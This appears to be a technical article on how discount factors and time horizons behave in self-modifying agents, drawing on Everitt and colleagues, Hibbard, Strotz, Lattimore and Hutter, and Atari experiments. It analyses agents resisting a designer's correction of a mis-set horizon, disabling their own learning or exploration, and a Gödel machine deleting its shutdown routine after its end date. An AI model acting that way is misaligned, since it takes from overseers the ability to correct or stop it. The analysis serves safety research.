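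An end date in the utility function also survives as long as later steps still count. Consider an agent with an end date of 10 and a γ close enough to 1 to ignore. At step 7 it could install a successor with an end date of 1,000, which would start the overhaul at step 8. The present agent would then collect 1 from steps 8 to 10 instead of 1.5, so it declines. The same reasoning holds through step 9, when the agent installs the policy for step 10. From step 10 on, the agent has no reason to refuse such a successor, because the successor would act only at steps that have no weight in the agent's utility function.

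### Hibbard's Proposition 4

Hibbard had proved a related result four years before. His policies return both an action and the policy to use next. The value of a policy π after history h is

$$v(\pi, h) = u(h) + \gamma\, v(\pi', ha'), \qquad \text{where } (a', \pi') = \pi(h),$$

and its value after an action is the average over the observations that may follow. The agent's own policy, π\*, picks the action and next policy that together have the highest value. By Proposition 4, the next policy it picks is always π\* itself.

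To prove this, Hibbard supposes that after some history the agent would do strictly better by installing another policy, π′. Then there must be some observation after which π′ has a higher value than π\*. Both policies receive the same utility at that point, so the advantage must come from the action and next policy that π′ picks there. But π\* by definition picks the best available combination at every history, so π′ can't pick a better one.

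He concludes that the agent "will not choose to modify its utility function or temporal discount". This is the most direct published statement that a horizon survives self-modification, but the conclusion depends on three assumptions.

Hibbard's proof requires a constant discount factor γ. He replaces his general time weights with γ because the recursive formula applies the same factor at every step. The proposition therefore covers geometric discounting but not an agent that looks only ten steps ahead. Hibbard proves that the agent won't install a different policy, including one that behaves as if γ were different.

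The environment must also be unable to read or write the agent's program. Write access would let someone else change the horizon, and read access can give the agent a reason to change it. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) gives the example of an agent that changes its goals so that it always honours contracts, which makes it easier for others to deal with. Similarly, an observer who can read the program might give a reward of 0.2, at the moment of choice, to any agent set to wait for the 0.9. Evaluated with the agent's current γ = 0.5, a patient successor is then worth 0.2 + 0.45 = 0.65, which is more than 0.6, so the agent gives up its short horizon. Modification independence excludes this case from Theorem 16 too.

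Finally, the agent must change its policy only for a strict gain. Hibbard asks why an agent would bother to modify itself for no improvement. He finds a similar rule in the Gödel machine, Jürgen Schmidhuber's design for a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will bring more utility. Orseau and Ring, whose 2011 model also lets an agent choose its next program, did not specify what happens when several programs have the same value.

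Everitt and colleagues see this last assumption as the main weakness of Hibbard's result. The result shows that at least one optimal policy never modifies itself, and an agent that follows the rule will follow that policy. Other optimal policies may still do harm, as an ignorant agent's can. Theorem 16 applies to every optimal policy of a realistic agent, however the agent breaks ties. Everitt and colleagues consider this more relevant to safety, because designers want a guarantee that nothing can go wrong, which the existence of one safe policy doesn't provide.

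Hibbard's rule preserves the horizon as written in the program even where no choice depends on it, which Theorem 16 does not guarantee. If the choice between 0.6 and 0.9 is the only one the agent will ever face, Theorem 16 allows it to change its factor from 0.5 to 0.6. Under Hibbard's rule the agent makes no change, because the edit brings no gain.

### Resistance to correction

An agent that judges changes by its present goals has an incentive to keep its horizon even if that horizon is mistaken. Everitt and colleagues list resistance to changes in an incorrectly specified utility function as the first of three drawbacks of realistic agents. This resistance is an inference from their theorem rather than part of it, because their model contains no designer who could make such a change from outside.

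Suppose a designer means to give an agent γ = 0.9 but sets it to 0.5 by mistake. The designer notices that the agent keeps taking 0.6 when it could have had 0.9 one step later, and asks it to install the right factor. The agent declines because, by its present factor, it would lose 0.15 each time the choice comes up. If the choice comes up at every second step, the total loss is 0.15(1 + 0.5² + 0.5⁴ + …) = 0.2, counted from the first choice. The agent would give up as much as 0.2 to prevent the designer from making the change anyway.

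The opposite mistake is harder to undo. If the designer wanted γ = 0.5 but set it to 0.99, the correction would replace a delayed reward worth 0.891 to the agent with an immediate one worth 0.6. The agent would lose 0.291 each time and about 14.6 in total. That is more than its maximum score for the next fifteen steps, so it would accept a long period of low reward to keep its horizon. The agent with γ = 0.5 has much less reason to resist correction, because it gives little weight to most of the choices that would be affected.

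Value learning, in which an agent learns what to pursue, runs into the same problem. A realistic agent that replaces its utility function whenever it learns more will want to turn itself into one that has stopped learning. If a designer gives an agent a provisional horizon and plans to adjust it later, the agent could make the provisional one permanent. The designer can avoid this by writing the planned change into the original utility function. Hibbard, for example, describes an agent that uses a training utility function until step M and its mature function afterwards. If one function of the history covers both periods from the start, the agent already wants the switch.

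Realistic agents may also remove their own tendency to explore. Designers sometimes make an agent take random actions so that it doesn't get stuck with a wrong model of the world. The agent usually expects these actions to lower its utility, so it has a reason to remove them. A short horizon strengthens that reason. Suppose an experiment lowers the current score by 0.3 and then raises every later score by 0.1. An agent with γ = 0.9 values the later gains at 0.9 and would run the experiment unprompted, but an agent with γ = 0.5 values them at only 0.1 and would not.

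### Does rationality require an agent to keep its goals?

All these results describe an agent that judges an edit by the goals it has when it makes the edit. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They dispute part of the instrumental convergence thesis, the thesis that agents with very different final goals will pursue many of the same means, such as staying alive and keeping their goals. Omohundro's argument is a standard source for this thesis.

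Southan and his co-authors distinguish means-rationality, which is taking suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, which is choosing one's ends for good reasons. The convergence thesis is only about means-rationality, because it is supposed to hold whatever the agent's ends are. They argue that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure of means-rationality, because the agent may take every required means to the goal while it has it, and means-rationality no longer requires those means once the agent has dropped the goal.

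Southan discussed the argument with critics in the LessWrong thread on *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*. In one example there, Ronya has the goal of eating cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night, when nobody is offering her cake, she decides to abandon the goal. By the time she declines a friend's cake on Tuesday, she no longer has the goal. Southan accepts that keeping a goal is usually useful for achieving it, and he does not predict that AI systems will abandon theirs. He claims only that they would not be irrational if they did.

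The same argument applies to horizons. An agent with a discount factor of γ = 0.5 changes it to 0.9 and on the next step chooses to wait for the larger reward. It now values waiting at 0.81 and the immediate reward at 0.6, so waiting is the right choice under its new factor. Before the edit it did not yet face this choice, so any mistake must have been the edit itself.

A critic in the thread says the mistake is there and gives the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and unless she presses a "goal preserve" button on the first day, she will lose the goal and never finish. The critic says Marian is irrational when she decides not to press it, because at that moment she wants the wall to be blue and knows she must keep her goal to make it so. Southan and his co-authors call this the delay objection. They reply that an agent can be means-rational and still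 set itself up to fail at a goal it "will not have at the moment of failure".

In the formal model, the critic is right about any agent that plans two or more steps ahead. If a finished wall is worth 1 on the second day and pressing the button carries no penalty, then with γ = 0.5, pressing it on the first day is worth 0.5 and not pressing it is worth 0. Pressing ranks higher for any γ above zero. Only an agent that gives no weight to anything after the present step is indifferent, because it doesn't care about any choice its successor makes. One participant in the thread concludes that the agent's myopia would have to be "really extreme" for the timing argument to work.

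Southan answers that myopia is irrelevant and that the disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. Another participant restates Ronya's goal as minimising how often she is offered cake and doesn't eat it. On the realistic count, she fails zero times if she keeps the goal and once if she abandons it. Southan counts zero failures in both cases, because after Monday night the goal is no longer hers.

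Southan's way of counting failures doesn't correspond to a realistic value function, and an agent that used it to choose actions would behave oddly. Suppose Ronya has a 10 per cent chance of missing the cake even if she keeps her goal. Keeping it then brings an expected 0.1 failures and abandoning it brings none, so an agent that minimised failures in this sense would abandon any goal it might fail to achieve. An agent that instead maximised successes, counting them only while it still had the goal, would keep the goal, because keeping it brings an expected 0.9 successes and abandoning it brings none. Southan doesn't propose either rule for choosing actions. He argues that abandoning a goal is permissible, whereas a value function ranks options and so must assign some value to losing the cake.

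The objection therefore does not affect Theorem 16, which is about agents that maximise realistic value. An agent that willingly gives up its goal when doing so lowers that value is not one of them. The objection does weaken the inference from "this system is rational" to "this system will keep its horizon", which also needs evidence that the system judges its future by its present goals. Southan accepts in the thread that AI systems might have preferences of this kind, but he regards that as a claim about how people will build them, not a consequence of rationality.

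The two-step reply also has a limit when the agent plans exactly two steps ahead, because such an agent checks only the next choice its successor will make. A participant in the thread describes an agent whose goal is to make paperclips without killing anyone. If no action at the second step would produce more paperclips by killing, the agent loses nothing by dropping the restriction at the first. Similarly, a two-step agent could replace a discount factor of 0.5 with 0.9 if the next step offered no choice between a smaller, earlier reward and a larger, later one. Its successor would then wait for the larger reward when that choice came.

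## Horizons that move with time, and what the agent replaces them with

Theorem 16 and Hibbard's proposition both concern agents that discount geometrically. An agent whose horizon moves forward with time is a harder case. In the machine example, an agent that always looks ten steps ahead makes a plan at step 1 and abandons it at step 8. If the agent can rewrite itself and foresees this conflict, it keeps the plan and gives up the moving horizon.

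### Plans that the planner will not follow

Economists knew of this conflict long before anyone applied it to artificial agents. Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a person who plans how to consume a fixed stock of goods over time and may reconsider the plan later. Strotz found that in general the person will not stick to the plan, even if their tastes and means turn out exactly as they expected.

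A person can weigh a future pleasure by its calendar date or by its distance from the present. Strotz gives the example of drinking champagne on 26 September. If the date matters because it is his birthday, the weight he gives the champagne stays the same as the day approaches. If the date matters because it is a certain number of months away, that weight changes every day, and the best plan may change too.

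A person who discounts future consumption by its distance from the present will still endorse their original plan later only if they discount at a constant rate, which Strotz calls the harmony case. The importance of 1958 relative to 1957 is then the same in 1957 as it was in 1956, so a 1956 plan for dividing consumption between those two years still looks right in 1957.

Anyone else who notices the problem can respond in two ways. The first is precommitment, which means removing the later choice or attaching a penalty to it. Strotz took his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, giving up interest he could have used. The second is consistent planning, which means choosing the best plan that one will actually carry out. A person who doesn't notice the problem keeps putting off unpleasant tasks until tomorrow, which Strotz calls the "mañana effect".

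### The condition for consistency

Lattimore and Hutter extend the analysis to agents whose time weights may change in any way from step to step. They call the weights time-consistent if, in every environment, the weights of an earlier step and those of a later step recommend the same choices from the later step on. By their Theorem 13, this is true exactly when for each step k there is a positive number $\alpha_k$ such that

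$$d^k_t = \alpha_k\, d^1_t \qquad \text{for all } t \ge k.$$

The weights that the agent uses at step k must be a multiple of those it used at step 1.

One half of the proof is that multiplying every weight by the same positive number multiplies the value of every plan by that number, so the best plan stays the best.

For the other half, Lattimore and Hutter use an environment that offers a single choice between an earlier and a later reward. Suppose step 11 counts 0.5 times as much as step 10 under the weights used at step 1, but only 0.45 times as much under the weights used at step 10. The agent can take a reward of 0.4 at step 10 or 0.85 at step 11. At step 1, it values the later reward at 0.425, relative to the weight of step 10, and plans to wait. At step 10, it values the same reward at about 0.38 and takes the 0.4. If the relative weight of two steps changes over time, some pair of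 rewards will produce such a reversal. To be consistent, the weights used at different times must therefore keep the same ratio between any two future steps, which makes them multiples of each other.

A fixed end date passes this test because the weights never change. A moving horizon of ten steps fails because the agent gives step 11 a weight of 0 at step 1 and a weight of 1 at step 2, and no multiple of 0 is 1. Hyperbolic weights also fail. With κ = 1, step 3 counts two thirds as much as step 2 when the agent is at step 1, but only half as much when the agent is at step 2.

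The theorem also shows why geometric discounting is the only consistent form in which a reward's weight depends only on how far away it is. Let $w_n$ be the weight of a reward n steps away. When the agent moves one step forward, a reward that was n + 1 steps away is now n steps away, so its weight changes from $w_{n+1}$ to $w_n$. Consistency requires this change to multiply every weight by the same number α. So $w_n = \alpha w_{n+1}$ for every n, and each further step of delay multiplies the weight by γ = 1/α.

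Consistent weights that do not slide are easy to construct. The designer can choose any weights for step 1 and have the agent keep using them. According to Lattimore and Hutter, all consistent weights have this form, apart from a change of scale.

### An agent that never collects

A time-inconsistent agent can end up with no reward at all. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can collect a reward once, at any step t it chooses. The reward is t/(t + 1), so it is 1/2 at step 1, 2/3 at step 2, 3/4 at step 3 and so on.

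An agent with a moving horizon of two steps counts the present step and the next one equally and ignores all later steps. At step 1 it can have 1/2 now or 2/3 at the next step, so it waits. At step 2 it can have 2/3 now or 3/4 at the next step, so it waits again. At every step it plans to collect at the next one, so it never collects anything.

A geometric agent does collect. At step 1, with γ = 0.9, it assigns values of 0.5, 0.6, 0.61 and 0.58 to collecting at steps 1, 2, 3 and 4, so it plans to collect at step 3. When step 3 comes, it still prefers 0.75 immediately to 0.8 one step later.

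Lattimore and Hutter regard the first agent's behaviour as the worst that inconsistency can produce. They add that inconsistency rarely seems to harm game-playing programs, which commonly search to a fixed depth, presumably because most strategic games do not reward postponement in this way.

### What the agent does if it can rewrite itself

Lattimore and Hutter do not discuss self-modification, but we can combine their time weights with the realistic value function of Everitt and colleagues by replacing the powers of γ with a realistic agent's current time weights.

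In the example, the two-step agent then has three options at step 1. It can collect 1/2 now. It can wait without editing itself, but then its successor will not collect at step 2, so the agent gets nothing within the two steps it counts. Or it can wait and install a successor that collects at step 2, which is worth 2/3. It chooses the third option.

The successor always acts as if steps 1 and 2 had a weight of 1 and all later steps a weight of 0. The agent has frozen the weights it had at step 1, and its moving horizon has become a fixed end date. An agent with a ten-step horizon that edits itself at step 1 gets an end date of 10 and collects 10/11 at step 10. If it cannot edit itself until step 8, it gets an end date of 17 and collects 17/18 at step 17. A designer who knows the length of the horizon but not when the agent will first be able to edit itself cannot predict the end date.

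The argument holds beyond this example. By the weights of step 1, no successor can be worth more than one that carries out the plan those weights rank highest. Installing that successor is therefore always optimal, provided it has a name. If the agent's weights are inconsistent, in some environments it would otherwise depart from that plan and lose value by the step 1 weights, so installing the successor is strictly better. The exception is an agent that counts only the present step, because it gives no weight to anything its successor does.

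The agent needs to freeze its weights only once. Its successor uses the step 1 weights at every later step, which satisfies the condition in Theorem 13, so the successor has no reason of this kind to edit itself again. In Strotz's terms, the agent has replaced weights based on distance from the present with weights based on calendar date. Miller and Yampolskiy's agent does the same when it rewrites its utility function on Monday.

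Omohundro's claim that agents protect their goals is true of this agent only if "goals" means its ranking of outcomes at the moment of the edit. The agent does not protect the rule that produced that ranking and would have produced a different one at the next step. A value-learning agent that stops itself from learning makes the same kind of edit for the same reason.

#### Objections and obstacles

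Strotz thought people don't bind themselves more often because they are unsure of their future tastes and opportunities, and will give something up to keep their options open. This objection has less force in the formal model, where a policy covers every possible history and the successor can still respond to whatever it observes. The agent fixes only how much each date counts. A cruder edit, such as a fixed list of actions, would remove the flexibility that Strotz says people want to keep.

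Even if a designer stores the time weights where the agent can't edit them, an agent that can rewrite its policy can install one that carries out its present plan. An agent that can rewrite its utility function can get the same result if its horizon is two or more steps. It can install a function that gives 1 when the latest action follows the plan made at step 1 and 0 otherwise. The successor's horizon still moves, but the successor gets the highest score at every step by following the old plan.

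An agent without foresight does not make the edit. Lattimore and Hutter describe an agent that wrongly believes it is time-consistent, and so always follows the plan that is best at the moment. It expects to collect the reward at the next step anyway, so it sees no benefit in installing a successor that will. It therefore keeps its moving horizon and never collects the reward.

### When freezing lengthens the horizon

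Freezing the weights shortens a moving horizon. At step 8, an agent with a ten-step horizon that hasn't modified itself would look as far as step 17, while one that froze its weights at step 1 looks only as far as step 10. Freezing hyperbolic weights instead lengthens the agent's effective horizon.

An agent at step k might give a reward at step t a weight of $1/(1+(t-k))^2$, so that the next step always counts a quarter as much as the present one. If the agent freezes these weights at step 1, its successor gives step t a weight of $1/t^2$. At step 100, the successor then counts the next step $(100/101)^2$, or about 0.98, times as much as the present one. The table shows this ratio for several kinds of agent, each of which freezes its weights at step 1.

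| Weights before the edit | Weight of the next step relative to the present, unedited | After the edit, at step 2 | At step 10 | At step 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving horizon, H = 10 | 1 | 1 | 0 | no weight left |
| Geometric, γ = 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Hyperbolic, exponent 2 | 0.25 | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.98 |
| Present bias | 0.495 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Whether the horizon grows depends on how the agent's impatience changes with distance. A hyperbolic agent minds a one-step delay less if the delay is far in the future. If it freezes its weights, its successor will still have that patience when the date arrives. An agent with a moving ten-step horizon is perfectly patient up to the tenth step and gives no weight to the eleventh, so if it freezes its weights, its successor reaches that limit as time passes. A geometric agent is equally impatient at every distance, so freezing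 its weights changes nothing.

The two-step overhaul, which raises the machine's reward from 0.5 to 1 per step, shows what the hyperbolic agent gains by freezing its weights. In this example, the agent can start the overhaul at any step. By the weights of step 1, never starting is worth about 0.82, starting at once is worth about 0.39, and starting at step 5, the best plan, is worth about 0.87. If the agent doesn't edit itself and believes it will keep to its plans, it will decide at step 2 to start at step 6, at step 3 to start at step 7, and so on, and it will never start the overhaul. If it freezes its weights at step 1, its successor starts the overhaul at step 5.

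The successor's horizon also keeps growing. An agent's quasi-horizon is its total remaining weight divided by the present step's weight. The unedited agent's is always about 1.6 steps, while the successor's is about 100 steps at step 100. The successor's weights belong to the family that Hutter calls power discounts, which lengthen an agent's horizon with age without making the agent inconsistent. If a designer gave an agent hyperbolic weights to keep it focused on the near future, one edit would remove most of that focus.

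The last row of the table describes an agent with present bias, which gives the present step extra weight but discounts geometrically between later steps. A reward now has a weight of 1, and a reward n steps away has a weight of 0.5 × 0.99ⁿ. Suppose this agent can have 0.6 at some step or 0.9 one step later. When the choice arises, it values waiting at about 0.45, so it takes the 0.6. One step earlier, it values the two options at about 0.30 and 0.44, so it wants its successor to wait. It therefore installs a successor with a discount factor of 0.99, which does wait. If the choice arises at step 1, however, the original agent still makes it and takes the 0.6.

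Strotz noticed the same pattern in people. They resolve to start saving next month or to stop smoking after the weekend, and the United States Army attracted volunteers by letting their service begin with a furlough. He explains that a person who commits in advance divides the future according to the "lower, but more level portion" of the discount curve, because the steep part applies only to the present, which the commitment does not affect.

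### Agents that cannot bind themselves

An agent may foresee that it will change its mind but be unable to prevent it. Lattimore and Hutter model such an agent as a game with one player for each time step. Each player chooses one action and judges the whole sequence of rewards by the weights of its own step.

In one example, the first player gives steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2, while the second player gives steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1. The first player can take 4 immediately, which it values at 8. Otherwise it takes 1 and leaves the second player to choose between 3 at step 2 and nothing afterwards, or 1 at step 2 and 3 at step 3. Including the 1 from step 1, the first player values these options at 5 and 9, so it would prefer the second player to wait. But the second player values them at 9 and 6, so it takes the 3.

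An agent that doesn't foresee this passes up the 4, expecting 9, and gets 5. An agent that foresees it but can't edit itself takes the 4, which is worth 8. An agent that can also edit itself installs a successor that waits, and gets 9. Foresight is therefore worth 3 here by the weights of step 1, and the ability to self-modify is worth another 1.

A changed version of the example shows that the second agent may not behave as if it had any fixed time weights. If the second player could take only 1 instead of 3 at step 2, it would wait for the 3 at step 3. The first player would then pass up the 4 and get 9. Making a later option worse has led the agent to choose the path that contains it, which no agent maximising a sum with fixed weights would do. Lattimore and Hutter use a similar pair of environments to prove that fixed weights can't always reproduce such an agent's behaviour.

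#### Existence and uniqueness

In a longer game, each player must predict what all the later players will do. Lattimore and Hutter look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, which is a policy that no player, at any history, could improve on by changing only its own action. They prove that at least one exists in every environment their assumptions allow, even with infinitely many players. To do this, they cut the game off after n steps, solve it backwards from the end, and let n grow. Some sequence of these solutions converges to a single policy, which is an equilibrium of the full game.

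There may be several equilibria with different values. The two-step agent in the collecting example has exactly two. In one, the players at odd steps collect and the players at even steps wait, so the agent gets 1/2 at step 1. In the other, the players at even steps collect and the players at odd steps wait, so it gets 2/3 at step 2. Each is stable because a player that waits knows the next player will collect, while a player that collects knows that if it waited, the next player would wait too, leaving it with nothing within its two steps.

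By the same reasoning, an agent with a ten-step horizon has ten equilibria. Depending on the equilibrium, it collects at a step from 1 to 10 and gets a reward from 1/2 to 10/11. Lattimore and Hutter suggest that the player that moves first could pick the equilibrium it likes best. But they also say that little is known about how players would settle on one, which they see as another reason to use consistent weights from the start.

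An agent that can rewrite itself avoids the problem, because the first player chooses every player's actions. How much the agent gains by this depends on which equilibrium it would otherwise play. In the two-step example, it gains 1/6 if the odd players would otherwise collect and nothing if the even players would.

The horizon can turn out very differently when an agent can't bind itself. Working in continuous time, Strotz concluded that such an agent, if it plans consistently, should act as if discounting at a constant rate, equal to the rate at which its true weights fall at the present moment. For the hyperbolic weights with exponent 2, that gives a discount factor of about 0.14 per step that never rises, whereas the factor for the agent that freezes its weights reaches about 0.98 by step 100. Strotz's calculation takes the amount left for later selves as given at each moment, so unlike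 the game between successive selves, it leaves out attempts to influence them by leaving more or less.

### When the weights are nearly consistent

Small departures from consistency do little harm. Lattimore and Hutter measure the harm as regret. This is the value of the best plan by the weights of step 1, minus the value, by the same weights, of what the agent gets if at each step it follows the plan that is best at that step. They measure the difference between the weights of steps j and k by adding up the differences for every future step that both cover:

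$$D_{j,k} = \sum_{t \ge \max(j,k)} \left| d^j_t - d^k_t \right| .$$

Let n be the first step from which the best plan has an expected value of at most ε left to collect. Then

$$\text{regret} \;\le\; \varepsilon + D_{1,n} + \sum_{k=1}^{n-1} D_{k,k+1}.$$

The regret is at most the total change in the weights over the relevant period, plus the small term ε. Lattimore and Hutter construct a case in which the regret is nearly as large as this bound, so the bound can't be improved much in general.

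They conclude that rounding errors in a geometric agent's weights can't cause serious trouble, and neither can cutting the weights off at a fixed distance, provided the distance is large enough. For an agent with γ = 0.9 that looks only fifty steps ahead, the formula limits the regret to about 0.10, out of a possible total of about 9.9. If the agent looks only ten steps ahead, the limit is about 4.5 out of 6.5, which offers little protection. For the agent that never collects, the limit is 4, which is more than it could get in two steps.

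The bound on regret also limits the incentive to self-modify. By freezing its weights at step 1, the agent secures the value of its best plan. Its gain over never editing itself and always following the plan it currently prefers is exactly the regret. A geometric agent with a distant cut-off would therefore not make the edit if that meant giving up more than a small fraction of one step's reward. If the edit requires giving up no reward, even a tiny gain is enough reason to make it.

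### Experiments on the cost of inconsistency

Two experiments have compared consistent and inconsistent agents. The researchers chose the time weights and the agents could not change them, so the results are evidence about what an agent loses by being inconsistent, not about whether it would rewrite itself.

The older one is a small simulation in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation* (Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues, 2017). Its agent knows its environment and plans by sampling possible futures. At each step, the agent could take a reward of 4 or continue along a path that gave 1,000 on the sixth step and nothing before. Over 200 steps, always taking the 4 earned 792 and always following the path earned 33,000.

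The geometric agents always followed the plan they had made one step earlier, whatever their discount factor. Of the eleven hyperbolic agents, with κ between 1.0 and 3.0, only the one with κ = 1.8 departed from its previous plan, and it did so at all 200 steps. At each step it planned to take the 4 once more and then set off along the path, and it ended with 792. Lamont and colleagues describe it as "eternally procrastinating".

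They also tested an agent with weights $t^{-1.01}$, which a hyperbolic agent with κ = 1 and an exponent of 1.01 would have if it froze its weights at step 1. The agent took the small reward for about 100 steps, then alternated, and finally followed the path every time, for a total of 15,412. It made no inconsistent choices.

The theory predicts both patterns, but the points at which they appear are hard to reconcile with the printed formulas. With κ = 1.8, a reward of 1,000 five steps away is worth 100, so the agent should have set off at once. The power-discounting agent should have too, since it values the same reward at about 160 at step 1. Lamont and colleagues also report that the agents with larger κ were the far-sighted ones, although a larger κ makes the weights fall faster. The simulation therefore illustrates procrastination better than it measures when procrastination begins.

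#### Fifty Atari games

Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) ran a much larger test in *Decoupling Time and Risk*. They trained agents with hyperbolic weights on 50 Atari games, with three runs per game and 40 million frames per run. They left out several especially difficult games, such as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

Moghimi and colleagues' agent learns to predict its future rewards under ten geometric discount factors at once and mixes the predictions to approximate hyperbolic weights. An earlier method by Fedus and colleagues uses the same mixture at every step, so a reward's weight always depends on its distance from the present. Moghimi and colleagues instead shift the mixture toward the larger factors as the game goes on, which keeps the weights as they were at the start. They describe their method as finding the best plan for an agent assumed to be committed to it. A self-modifying agent would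 make that commitment by editing itself, whereas this agent has it built into its program.

The agent needs the elapsed time to shift the mixture, and this information might help it play better even without the shift. Moghimi and colleagues therefore added a second sliding agent that also receives the time. They also compared their agent with two geometric agents, one with γ = 0.99 and one that learns all ten factors but acts on the largest.

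| Compared with | Receives the time? | Games in which the frozen weights did better | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sliding hyperbolic weights | no | 39 of 50 | 18.1% |
| Sliding hyperbolic weights | yes | 33 of 50 | 8.0% |
| Geometric, γ = 0.99 | no | 40 of 50 | 51.3% |
| Geometric, largest of ten factors | no | 36 of 50 | 17.0% |

The second row is the fairest test of consistency. Its mean improvement is 15.7 per cent, compared with 39.9 per cent in the first row, so much of the original advantage may come from knowing the time. The means are less reliable than the medians, because a game in which the other agent scores close to zero can produce an enormous percentage. With only three runs per game, some individual results could easily be due to chance.

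Even the second row does not fully isolate the effect of consistency. Frozen hyperbolic weights make an agent more patient as a game proceeds, while sliding weights do not. If the scores are undiscounted totals, as is usual for these games, extra patience could raise them whether or not the agent's plans are consistent. The last row is some evidence against patience as the explanation, since an agent that always acts on the largest discount factor is both patient and consistent, yet it usually did worse. But that agent did not receive the time. Testing a geometric agent that had the same large factor and received the time would have made it easier to separate the effects of patience and consistency.

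## What the agent does with the time after its horizon

If an agent that looks ten steps ahead freezes its weights at step 1, its successor's horizon ends at step 10. The successor is still running at step 11, but by its own standard it has nothing left to gain or lose. Everitt and colleagues do not discuss this situation, but their definitions have clear consequences for it.

If the end date is in the utility function, every action from step 11 onward has a realistic value of zero, whatever move it makes and whatever policy it installs. Theorem 16 compares the value of the successor's choices with that of the original policy's choices, and at step 11 both are zero. The theorem therefore holds both for a successor that does nothing and for one that tries to maximise the machine's output forever with every resource it can reach. The proof excludes bad successors by finding a case where they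 would do strictly worse, and no such case exists after the end date.

The agent can install such a successor as early as step 1, by choosing a policy that makes the original's moves through step 10 and then pursues some other goal without limit. The original utility function gives this policy the same value as one that switches itself off at step 11, and an observer could not tell the two apart during the first ten steps.

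However, the agent is indifferent to whether its successor is unlimited, so what is running at step 11 depends on how the agent breaks ties.

### Rules for breaking ties

Theorem 16 allows an optimal policy to break ties in any way, so after the horizon any named policy could determine the agent's actions.

Hibbard's agent changes its policy only for a strict gain. His proof requires a constant discount factor but doesn't restrict the utility function, so the result still applies if the utility function contains an end date. The agent running at step 11 is then the original one. Its moves in the world are still unpredictable, because Hibbard lets the agent pick any move with the highest value in combination with its present policy. At step 11 all moves have the same value, so the agent might leave the machine running or break it.

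*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the machine a similar rule, but requires it to prove that a change to its code is a gain before making the change. If the machine's utility function has an end date, no rewrite after that date can increase its utility, so a machine that reasons correctly will never find such a proof then. It keeps its code and goes on searching for one.

A fourth rule is to choose the first option in a fixed list. Orseau and Ring, in a paper in *Artificial General Intelligence* (Schmidhuber, Thórisson and Looks, 2011), break ties between the actions of their basic agents in lexicographical order, as in a dictionary. They don't repeat the rule for their self-modifying agents. If it applied there too, the agent at step 11 would install whichever program came first in the list, and a designer could put a program that does nothing first.

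| Rule for ties | Program running at step 11 | Moves from step 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Any choice | could be any program with a name | unpredictable |
| Change only for a strict gain | the original | unpredictable |
| Change only after a proof of gain | the last version proved useful by step 10 | whatever that version does |
| First in a fixed list | the first program in the list | whatever that program does |

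Requiring a strict gain protects the program only from changes that bring no benefit before the end date. Suppose the program includes a routine that switches the machine off at step 11 and contributes nothing to the first ten steps. If deleting it saves computing time and raises the score before step 10 by 0.01, the deletion is a strict gain. Hibbard's formal model leaves out computing time, but Schmidhuber (2005) includes it in the Gödel machine's utility function. With an end date of 10, the Gödel machine could therefore prove that deleting its shutdown routine is useful.

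In a piece published by Serious Science, Schmidhuber considers the related worry that the proof permitting a rewrite seems to cover only the first change, so later changes could be destructive. He answers that his optimality theorem solves this problem, because the machine makes the first change only if it is provably useful. But "useful" means useful by the machine's utility function. If that function ignores everything after step 10, a rewrite can pass the test even if it leads to destructive changes at step 11.

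### Does planning far ahead harm near results?

Before its end date, an agent may have a reason to refuse a successor with a longer horizon, because a successor that plans for the far future might do worse in the near future. This reason exists only when near and far rewards conflict, so not every agent limited to k steps has this reason to keep its limit.

In the machine example, a successor with no end date starts the two-step overhaul at once. The table shows how much the original agent loses as a result, depending on how many steps remain before its end date when the successor takes over.

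| Steps left | Score if the machine is left alone | Score if the overhaul starts now | Cost of the unlimited successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 10 | 5 | 8 | 0 |

With ten steps left, both agents want the overhaul, so the original agent loses nothing by removing its limit. It has a reason to keep the limit only if it expects to face the decision with fewer than four steps left.

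Even when near and far rewards conflict, the agent can choose an unlimited successor without lowering its own score. This successor first maximises the total score up to step 10, and uses later rewards only to choose between plans with the same total. With three steps left, it leaves the machine alone, and at step 11 it starts the overhaul. The original agent therefore has a reason to refuse successors that sacrifice near rewards, but that reason doesn't apply to every successor that cares about the far future.

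Such a successor may also behave differently before step 10. If two moves both earn 0.5 and one also secures a power supply for later, the successor will choose that one, whereas the original agent was indifferent between them. How much the successor can prepare this way depends on the environment. If every step spent on preparation reduces the present score, the successor will not prepare until the end date has passed.

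### The price of a distant change

Geometric discounting never makes the future worthless, so a geometric agent always has some reason to refuse a successor that will perform worse. Everitt and colleagues' bound on distant utility shows how strong that reason can be. If a change affects the agent's behaviour only from n steps ahead, the most it can cost is

$$\gamma^n + \gamma^{n+1} + \gamma^{n+2} + \dots = \frac{\gamma^n}{1-\gamma}.$$

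This is the loss if the original policy would have scored 1 at each of those steps and the successor scores 0. The table lists the maximum loss for several agents at step 1.

| Agent | Change takes effect 5 steps ahead | 20 steps ahead | 100 steps ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.000002 | less than 10⁻²⁹ |
| γ = 0.9 | 5.9 | 1.2 | 0.0003 |
| γ = 0.99 | 95 | 82 | 37 |
| End date 10, no discounting | 5 | 0 | 0 |

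The bound can be read as the largest immediate reward the agent would require to accept the change. An agent with γ = 0.5 would let someone ruin everything after the first twenty steps in exchange for an extra 0.000002 now. For an agent with γ = 0.99, nothing in the first twenty steps could compensate for the same loss, since those steps are worth at most 18 in total.

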